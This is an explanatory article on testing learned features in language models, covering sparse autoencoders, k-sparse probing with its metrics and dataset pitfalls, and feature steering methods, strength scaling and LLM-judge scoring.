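# Sparse Probing and Feature Steering as Tests of Learned Features in Language Models

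## Learned features in language models and why they need testing

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which a reader cannot interpret on their own. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to make sense of these numbers by decomposition, which rewrites them as a combination of many separate units, called learned features, with only a few active at once. One feature might be active on text in Arabic script, another on strings of DNA letters.

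Nobody has a list of the features a model really contains, so researchers cannot check a decomposition against one. Two tests provide a partial check. In sparse probing, researchers test whether one or a few features are enough to detect a concept, meaning a property of text that people can name and label, such as "is in French". In feature steering, they increase a feature's strength while the model generates text and see whether the text changes as expected.

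### Activations and neurons

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in this research, the vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. Any vector that the model computes along the way is an activation. Activations hold rich information about the model's computations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "lists of raw numbers" that are opaque to a human reader.

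Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple function such as setting negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

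Some neurons in language models respond to one recognisable property, but many don't. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An observer who sees it active learns very little, because any of four unrelated things could be the cause.

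### Superposition

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It starts from the assumption that a model represents a property of its input as a direction in the space of activations, and that this direction need not line up with any one neuron. An activation x is then a sum of such directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

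Each fⱼ is the direction for one underlying property, and aⱼ is a nonnegative number measuring how strongly that property is present. The sum is sparse, meaning that almost all the aⱼ are zero on any given token. The distinctive claim is that m, the number of directions, is much larger than n, the number of dimensions in x.

That sounds impossible, since only n directions can stand at right angles to one another in n dimensions. Three directions in a plane show how it can work. Elhage and colleagues give the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse properties as an equilateral triangle, for example:

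- f₁ = (1, 0)
- f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first property is present, with strength 1, then x = (1, 0). We read each property by taking the dot product of x with its direction (multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up), which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two readings should be 0. These errors are called interference, and they come from packing the directions too closely. Both are negative here, so setting negative numbers to zero removes them. If the first two properties are present together, x = (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel and x is zero. The scheme therefore fails when several properties coincide. But if each is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two of them coincide on only about 0.03% of tokens, so the model can represent a third property with errors on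 very few tokens.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data can represent more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Given five properties and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important properties when the properties were often present, and represented more as they became rarer. The researchers had chosen these properties themselves, and they said it was very unclear how much of the result carries over to real models.

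### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposes a way to look for the directions if real models do use superposition. The method searches for a set of directions such that a few of them at a time are enough to rebuild any activation. Mathematicians had known this problem as sparse dictionary learning since at least the 1990s.

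A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that solves the problem approximately. Researchers train it on activations collected from one place in a trained language model, without changing the model itself. For each activation x, the SAE computes the following.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, with one row for each feature, and adds a list of constants b. This gives every feature a score.
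2. An activation function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, does this to every negative score. The result, z = σ(Ex + b), holds the activation value of each feature on this token.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c, where c is another list of constants. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds when it is active.
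4. The loss scores the result, and training adjusts E, D, b and c to bring its average down.

In the standard version the loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its strength. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, an SAE could memorise its training data, while too strong a penalty makes it lose information that the reconstruction needs. Training also holds every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could keep the penalty small by using tiny activation values and very long directions.

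The triangle from before can serve as a small dictionary. Let the three decoder directions be f₁, f₂ and f₃, let the encoder use the same directions with all constants at zero, and take x = (0.8, 0.2). The scores are 0.8, −0.23 and −0.57. ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero, so z = (0.8, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. The table compares this result with two other settings of z that a different encoder could produce.

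| Activation values z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss at λ = 0.05 | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| (0.92, 0.23, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.057 | 0.229 |
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.190 |

When the penalty is small, the perfect reconstruction from two features has the lowest loss. When it is larger, a single feature gives the lowest loss despite its reconstruction error. In the last row, at λ = 0.2, the loss falls further when the one active feature drops from 0.8 to 0.7, although the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty therefore lowers the values of features that should be active, as well as silencing the rest. Newer designs avoid this by choosing the active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets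 any score below it to zero, and its loss counts active features instead of summing their values.

An SAE's full set of features is its dictionary, and the number of features is its width. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Bricken and colleagues decomposed their 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values from 10 to 150, so nearly all features are inactive on any given token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight evaluations for SAEs, reports that earlier work found the most interpretable features at an L0 between 20 and 200.

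An SAE can be trained on the residual stream, the output of attention or the output of an MLP. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. It is therefore a sparse replacement for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE represents a single activation. The mixture of decoders, a later design, also replaces an MLP layer.

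Training produces features with index numbers but no names. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "sentiment terms". A language model then uses the description to predict which passages in a mix of new ones activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions.

Full decomposition is no longer every team's main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues did their work, has shifted towards research likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, train a language model to describe an activation directly in words. But SAE dictionaries for open models are still widely used, and it is still unclear whether to trust their features.

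### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The obvious way to grade an SAE is by how well it does what it is trained to do. Researchers often report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. They also replace the real activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become. The score for this test, loss recovered, is (H\* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H\* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. For example, if H is 2.0, H\* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss.

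An SAE can have excellent sparsity and reconstruction scores even when its features are worthless. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1. Its dictionary has a separate feature for every activation the model could produce, each pointing exactly along its own activation. One feature is active per token and the reconstruction error is zero, but the dictionary only renumbers the original activations.

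Real dictionaries are finite, which forces tokens to share features, but this sharing doesn't necessarily push the features towards the model's own directions. In the miniature example, a feature pointing along (0.8, 0.2) would rebuild that activation perfectly with a single active unit, and the activation alone is not enough to determine whether this feature or the triangle is correct. More data narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out that mathematicians already knew that sparse dictionary learning can lack a unique answer. In one of their tests on artificial data, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered under a tenth of the known features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and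 colleagues (2026) treat reconstruction and the recovery of real structure as separate results that each need their own evidence.

Researchers can check learned features against ground truth when the data is artificial, but a real language model has no ground truth and no agreed substitute. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single satisfactory measure of whether their SAE was working and did not find one. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on a reliable metric. Automated interpretability helps, but a good description covers only when a feature is active. Bricken and colleagues also note that an SAE is trained only on activations, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that play no part in how the model works.

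The researchers examined both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One feature seemed to represent Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero worsened the model's predictions of Arabic characters. The researchers also held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and judged that the change in the text fitted their interpretation of the feature. The evidence from these interventions is particularly persuasive because SAE training doesn't use a feature's effect on the output, so it doesn't build in a match between that effect and what activates the feature. However, the example is favourable because the researchers picked features that were easy to analyse, and Arabic, unlike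 most concepts, has its own block of characters.

Sparse probing and steering extend these checks to many features and to less clearly defined concepts. They test whether a feature is specialised, meaning that it responds to one concept and little else, and whether it is usable, meaning that a person can use it to detect a concept or change the model's behaviour predictably. Having one property does not guarantee the other. For example, a feature might track the sentiment of a review very closely without affecting the mood of the model's writing when someone increases its activation.

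## How sparse probing works and what it measures

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property of the text. For example, to find out whether the activations contain information about whether a text is in French, they run French and non-French passages through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a classifier that uses an activation to estimate the probability that the text is French. If the classifier does well on new passages, the activations at that layer contain this information.

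An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, each with its own coefficient. Its success shows that the information is somewhere in the activation, but not that any single unit carries it. A powerful probe might also compute the concept from simpler information in the activation, and its success would then be little evidence that the model represents the concept.

A k-sparse probe uses at most k units, which can be neurons or SAE features, to detect a concept. At k = 1, it tests whether a single unit is enough. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for neurons, and others later applied it to SAEs. An SAE learns its features without labels, so a single feature that detects French well is some evidence that the SAE learned the concept on its own.

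### The procedure

1. **Build labelled text.** Researchers collect passages that contain the concept (positives) and passages that don't (negatives), and hold some back for the final test. Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 training and 1,000 test passages for each concept.
2. **Record activations.** They run the passages through the model. For an SAE, they also run the encoder to get the features' activation values.
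3. **Pool over tokens.** A passage has many tokens but one label, so they reduce each unit's values to a single number per passage.
4. **Rank the units** by how much their average value differs between positives and negatives.
5. **Keep the top k** and discard the rest.
6. **Fit a logistic regression** to the k remaining values.
7. **Score the probe** on the held-out passages.

The three common ways to pool a feature's values over a passage are to take the last token's value, the mean or the maximum. If a feature has the values 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 on a five-token passage, these give 0, 1.2 and 6. The model computes the last token's value with the whole passage in context, but that value misses a feature that is active only in the middle. The maximum catches that feature, but one stray activation can dominate it. The mean falls between the two, and Karvonen and colleagues chose it because it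 gave slightly higher accuracy than the maximum. Pooling also hides which tokens activate a feature, so after averaging, a feature for French nouns can look much like one for French in general.

For the ranking, let zᵢⱼ be the pooled value of unit j on passage i, P the set of positive passages and N the set of negative ones. The score of unit j is the difference between its two class means:

sⱼ = (1/|P|) Σ zᵢⱼ (over i in P) − (1/|N|) Σ zᵢⱼ (over i in N)

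A feature that averages 2.4 on French passages and 0.1 on the others scores 2.3, the difference between the two averages. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use the absolute value of this difference, so features that are more active when the concept is missing can also score highly. For the concept "this historical figure is male", their best single feature responded to references to women.

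The logistic regression computes a probability from the k values it receives:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ + b))

Training sets the coefficients w and the constant b. With one unit, this amounts to choosing a cut-off. For example, if w is 2 and b is −3, p rises above 0.5 when the feature's value rises above 1.5.

### Scoring a probe

Suppose a one-feature probe for French faces 1,000 held-out passages, of which 200 are French, with these results:

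| | Flagged as French | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| French (200) | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Not French (800) | 70 false positives (FP) | 730 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged passages that are French, and recall is the share of French passages that the probe flags. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high.

- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 250 = 0.72
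- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 0.90
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.296 / 1.62 = 0.80

Accuracy, the share of all passages the probe classifies correctly, is 0.91 here. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.80 despite a recall of zero.

All these numbers depend on the cut-off. A stricter cut-off that left 120 true positives and 5 false positives would raise precision to 0.96, lower recall to 0.60 and give an F1 of 0.74. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gurnee and colleagues report mainly F1, and Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy, so a score of 0.8 means something different in each paper.

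### Other ways to choose the units

Ranking features by difference in means can put a worse feature first. If feature A has the value 10 on a fifth of the French passages and 0 elsewhere, while feature B has the value 1 on every French passage and 0 elsewhere, A scores 2 and B scores 1. A ranks first, although B would classify every passage correctly. A poor result at k = 1 can therefore come from the ranking rather than from the dictionary. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) reported a related problem in earlier work on neurons. Researchers commonly used the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking, which made it hard to separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking.

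With k = 1 it is possible to try every unit, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains over 730 billion different sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues describe several alternatives to the difference in means:

- Mutual information measures how much a unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It can pick up relationships that a difference in means would miss.
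- L1 selection first trains a probe on all the units with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, then keeps the units with the largest ones.
- Adaptive thresholding repeats this kind of pruning. It trains a probe, drops the units with the smallest coefficients, retrains on the rest, and continues until k are left.
- Optimal sparse probing searches for the set of k units that provably gives the best fit to the training data. This is practical only for small k.

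They compared most of these rules on neurons, averaging F1 over all their models and concepts and using the best layer for each.

| Selection rule | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 selection | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

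Ranking neurons by difference in means takes the least compute. It does about as well as the other rules at k = 1 and slightly worse than two of them at k = 8, so later benchmarks mostly use it. However, to save computing time, the researchers first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means, and to 50 for optimal sparse probing. The other rules therefore could not select any good neurons that fell below those cutoffs.

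### From neurons to learned features

Gurnee and colleagues probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 concepts in ten groups, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. Some of the clearest results were for neurons that respond to the kind of text the model is processing. One neuron responded to French. Another, in the 1-billion-parameter model, was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word.

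The French probe used averages over whole passages, so the researchers also recorded the neuron's value on every token to make sure it wasn't responding only to something narrower, such as French nouns. They then held the neuron at zero while the model ran. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, holding one French neuron at zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model evidently depends much less on any single neuron for French, even though a probe can still find one that detects it.

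Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, carried the test over to SAEs. They reasoned that a good SAE ought to contain features for certain familiar concepts, and collected 61 yes-or-no datasets to check, covering matters such as the sentiment of product reviews, the language of a text and a person's occupation. For each dataset they fitted a separate one-feature probe to every feature in the dictionary and kept the best result:

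probe loss = the minimum, over i, w and b, of −average[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here i is the feature, y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and p is the probability that the logistic regression computes from feature i. A lower loss is better. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, while one that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105.

This version tries every feature, so it needs no ranking rule. It also uses each feature's score before the activation function sets most scores to zero. A feature can therefore do well even on text where it would be inactive, so the test evaluates the encoder's directions more than the SAE's final sparse values.

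Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Probes on the best single numbers in the residual stream had a loss of 0.600. Probes on SAE features had a lower loss, and their results improved during SAE training even though the SAEs were trained without labels. This is the main reason to take the test seriously. It still calls for caution, mainly because some features in a very large dictionary will match a concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out. Gao and colleagues also called the metric "quite noisy" and said it made "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

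In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) has since measured the noise. He ran two versions of the test five times each on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The SAEBench version uses five datasets, and the other uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, which *SAE Probes Benchmark* provides as a software package.

| Version | Accuracy at k = 1 | Accuracy at k = 5 | Smallest reliable difference at k = 1 |
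|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.035 |
| 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.004 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. The larger collection gives far steadier results. For the same SAE, going from one feature to five adds 13 percentage points in one version and under 4 in the other. How concentrated a dictionary's concepts appear to be therefore depends a good deal on which concepts the researchers pick and how they fit the probe.

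Small differences between SAEs remain hard to measure. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. On the SAEBench version at k = 1, a different variant scored best in each round. The larger collection showed real but small differences between the variants at k = 1 and k = 5.

### What precision and recall suggest

When a single unit fits a concept imperfectly, its errors can suggest what it responds to. A unit with high recall but low precision is active on nearly all the positives but also on many negatives, so it may represent something broader than the concept, or several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French.

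In the largest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs and found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles used to describe nouns. A probe for verbs in general found a neuron with the opposite pattern, active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Neither neuron matches a category from a grammar book, but this doesn't mean that either is malfunctioning. The researchers warn against assuming that a model will divide up language in the way people find convenient.

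If sparse probes all score low, the concept may be missing from the activations, or it may be present but not captured by any small set of units. An ordinary probe on all the units helps distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for false statements in a dataset of true and false completions. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The activations therefore differed between true and false completions, but the researchers suspected that the probes were detecting unexpected completions in general rather than falsehood.

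An SAE may also fail to learn a concept that the model represents cleanly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows this with artificial activations generated from a known set of features. The best SAE design peaked at an F1 of about 0.88, and ordinary probes trained on the same activations did better, so in that setting, at least, some of the shortfall came from the SAE.

### The choice of examples

A probe can only separate the kinds of text that its dataset contains, so the negative examples largely determine which concept it tests. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the dataset consists of people's names, some of them politicians, a feature for politicians will score well. A feature for anything political, including phrases like "The Democratic Party", will also score well, because the dataset has no political text apart from the names. If the negatives are random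 tokens instead, a feature for people in general will score well too, since few random tokens refer to people. To isolate politicians, the negatives would need to include other people and political text that doesn't name a politician.

The same researchers ran into this problem with two-word phrases such as "social security". They chose phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, and used negative examples that contained only one of the two words. Many individual neurons separated the phrases from these examples almost perfectly. But in a much wider sample of text, the same neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The near-perfect scores did not show that the neurons were specialised, because the dataset had not tested them on unrelated phrases.

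Rare concepts cause a similar problem even when the negatives are a random sample. Suppose a feature is active on 95% of the tokens in paper titles and on 0.5% of all other tokens. In a dataset with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it has 950 true positives and 5 false positives, for a precision of 0.99. If only one token in 1,000 of ordinary text belongs to a title, a million tokens will yield 950 true positives and 4,995 false positives, and precision drops to 0.16. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example, a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. Titles made up less than half of the text on which it was active, and the rest was section headings.

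A probe can also score well by using an accidental difference between the classes in its dataset. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written passages were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probe used only the last token, where this difference is clearest. Another feature identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although it seemed to respond to strings of numbers.

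A feature can score poorly because the dataset's labels are wrong. One feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. When Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences on which the feature and the labels disagreed, many of those labelled grammatical looked ungrammatical to them. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the majority judgment differed from the label in 25% of cases. Where the majority and the label differed, the feature agreed with the majority more often than an ordinary probe did. The language models may also have made mistakes.

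Testing a feature in a new setting can show that it is narrower than its score suggests. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase. The feature detected the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, which English test sentences alone could not have shown.

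### Superposition or composition

Researchers often run the same probe at several values of k. If a probe on one unit does badly and a probe on three does well, one possible explanation is that the concept is in superposition, stored across units that each also respond to unrelated things. For example, three neurons in the same layer each activate on "social security" and on many other phrases, so none of them identifies it reliably. The other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

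The same pattern of scores can arise when every unit has one clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a living female soccer player. They had found separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for particular sports, and a model has little need for another neuron that represents the combination. Imagine 800 people, 100 for each combination of living or dead, female or male, and soccer player or not, and three units that each detect one of these properties without error. A probe that gives equal weight to the two classes would produce these results:

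| k | Units used | People flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soccer | 400 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | soccer, female | 200 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | soccer, female, living | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A probe with three units only has to add their values and check that all three are active. The concept is composed of simpler ones, so the poor result at k = 1 doesn't mean that any unit is defective.

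A model can also compose a concept as a union of narrower ones. It might have no unit for athletes but one for each sport, so a probe for athletes would need several units. Chanin gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent as "capital L or lowercase l". Larger models may divide concepts more finely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model could have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The larger model would score lower at k = 1 for "all capitals", despite making more distinctions.

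Unions are fairly easy to recognise, because usually only one of the units is active on each positive example. For the soccer player, all three units are active together, as they would be in superposition, so the probe's data can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher has to check whether each unit has a coherent meaning by itself across a wide range of other text.

This matters for SAEs because they are meant to undo superposition. If a concept needs three features and each has a clear meaning, the SAE may simply divide the concept more finely than the labels do. If the three features make sense only when added together, the SAE has failed to disentangle the concept. A k-sparse probe would give the same scores in both cases.

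### What probing leaves open about cause

Probing relates activations to labels without changing the model, so a high score cannot show that the model uses the feature. Antverg and Belinkov compared the information neurons encode with the information a model uses, and found that the two differ.

Gurnee and colleagues silenced individual neurons to test whether the model used them. Silencing the French neuron in the smallest model made its predictions of French worse, so that neuron did contribute to them. The researchers also silenced neurons that detected a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, and asked the model to classify people by these properties. Silencing any one of these neurons had very little effect. The model may have worked out the property earlier, with these neurons merely responding to it, or other neurons may have taken over. High probing scores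 were compatible with both explanations, and the researchers could not tell which was right.

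## How steering with a feature works and how it is scored

Steering can provide causal evidence that probing cannot. If turning up a feature for French makes the model answer English questions in French, the feature can affect the output in the way its label suggests. This doesn't prove that the model relies on the feature when it writes French without steering.

### Adding, clamping and zeroing

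Let x be the activation at one layer on one token, zⱼ the activation value of feature j, and dⱼ the feature's decoder direction, with length 1. The table gives three common ways to change x to x′. Its last column applies them to the miniature SAE from earlier, where x = (0.8, 0.2) and the first feature has direction (1, 0) and value 0.8.

| Intervention | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
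| Adding with strength s | x′ = x + s·dⱼ | (3.8, 0.2) for s = 3 |
| Clamping to a value v | x′ = x + (v − zⱼ)·dⱼ | (3, 0.2) for v = 3 |
| Setting to zero | x′ = x − zⱼ·dⱼ | (0, 0.2) |

Adding changes the activation by the same amount on every token, while clamping sets the feature to the same value on every token. On a token where the feature is inactive, adding 3 and clamping to 3 are the same operation. Setting the feature to zero does nothing on such a token, but adding the feature with a negative strength still changes the activation.

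Another way to clamp a feature is to edit its value, run the decoder, and replace x with the reconstruction. In the example this gives (3, 0), because the SAE's reconstruction leaves out the 0.2. This method therefore adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the intended change. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a comparison of steering methods, avoids the error by adding the decoder direction directly to the activation. The clamping formula in the table also avoids it by leaving the rest of x unchanged.

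### Strength and the length of the activation

The effect of a given steering strength depends on the length of the activation. Suppose researchers add a direction of length 1 at strength 100 to an activation of length 50, and the two are at right angles. The new activation has length √(50² + 100²) ≈ 112 and points 63 degrees away from the original. The added feature is now twice as large as the original activation, which carries the information that later layers need. If the original activation had length 1,577, the same addition would turn it by less than 4 degrees.

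In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of the activation vectors at the layer they steered in three small open models, then set the range of steering strengths to match.

| Model | Average length of the activation | Range of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | −1,000 to 1,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | −400 to 400 |
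| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | −10 to 10 |

Length also varies within a model. The Qwen figure is an average over prompt tokens, while the tokens the model generated averaged only about 840. A fixed strength therefore has nearly twice the relative effect on the generated text as on the prompt.

Other researchers express strength relative to the feature's own activation values. In *Many Are My Names*, a study of how a model represents its default assistant and the characters it plays, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) use

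x′ = x + α·m·dⱼ

where m is the highest activation value they observed for the feature and α is 2 or −2. If m is 40, an α of 2 adds a vector of length 80. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, argue that one constant can have very different effects on different tokens. They set the chosen feature to α times the largest value that any feature has on that token, so an α above 1 makes it the strongest feature present. To compare different steering methods, they measure how far each one moves the activation from where it was, scaled for size. Without some such conversion, a "strength of 5" in one paper can't be compared with a "strength of 5" in another.

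Raising the strength can also change the kind of effect steering has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that is active when the model says it is not a person. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At strength 500, the model tended to write like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these texts were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers were gone. A researcher who tested only one strength could have described the feature quite differently.

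### When other features carry the same information

Setting a feature to zero to test whether the model needs it can be misleading when several features have the same effect. Suppose that later layers produce French whenever at least one of three features is active. Zeroing any one of them changes nothing because the other two remain active, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, even though zeroing all three would stop the French. Turning up any one of them would be enough to produce French, so steering upwards and zeroing can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature.

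Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar effect in Qwen, though they used negative steering rather than zeroing. They chose three features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder, whose decoder directions were nearly at right angles to one another. Steering any one of them at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Steering all three at −500 kept the grammar of both texts but replaced their content with placeholder words, even though the labels have no obvious connection to soup or tyres.

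Finding no effect from zeroing one feature is weak evidence that the feature is unimportant. A clear effect is more informative, provided the researchers have ruled out general damage to the model.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Steering with SAE features became widely known in May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. For selected features, they tried to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature's value changes the model's behaviour to match.

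One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version, Golden Gate Claude, for about a day.

Other experiments in *Scaling Monosemanticity* are harder to explain as merely inserting a topic. One feature was active on many kinds of mistake in computer code, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. Clamping it to five times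 its maximum made the model treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answer 3.

The researchers had interpreted the bridge feature using only text on which it was active, then intervened on text where it was inactive. Their interpretation therefore made a prediction that could have failed, and the effect matched it. But they had picked features with straightforward interpretations and reported individual examples, so the results couldn't show how often such predictions succeed across a dictionary. To measure that, researchers needed a way to score thousands of steered texts.

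### Scoring free text

The usual solution is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, give the model an ordinary instruction, steer it while it answers, and ask the judge for three grades of 0, 1 or 2:

- concept, for how well the answer incorporates the concept
- instruction, for how well the answer relates to what the user asked
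- fluency, for how well the text reads

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any grade is 0. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks for advice on baking bread. An answer that is full of the bridge, drifts somewhat from bread and reads a little awkwardly might get the grades 2, 1 and 1. Its score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. An answer with the grades 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. The ordinary average would be 1.33 in both cases, so it would treat unreadable text about bridges and bread as equal to a usable answer.

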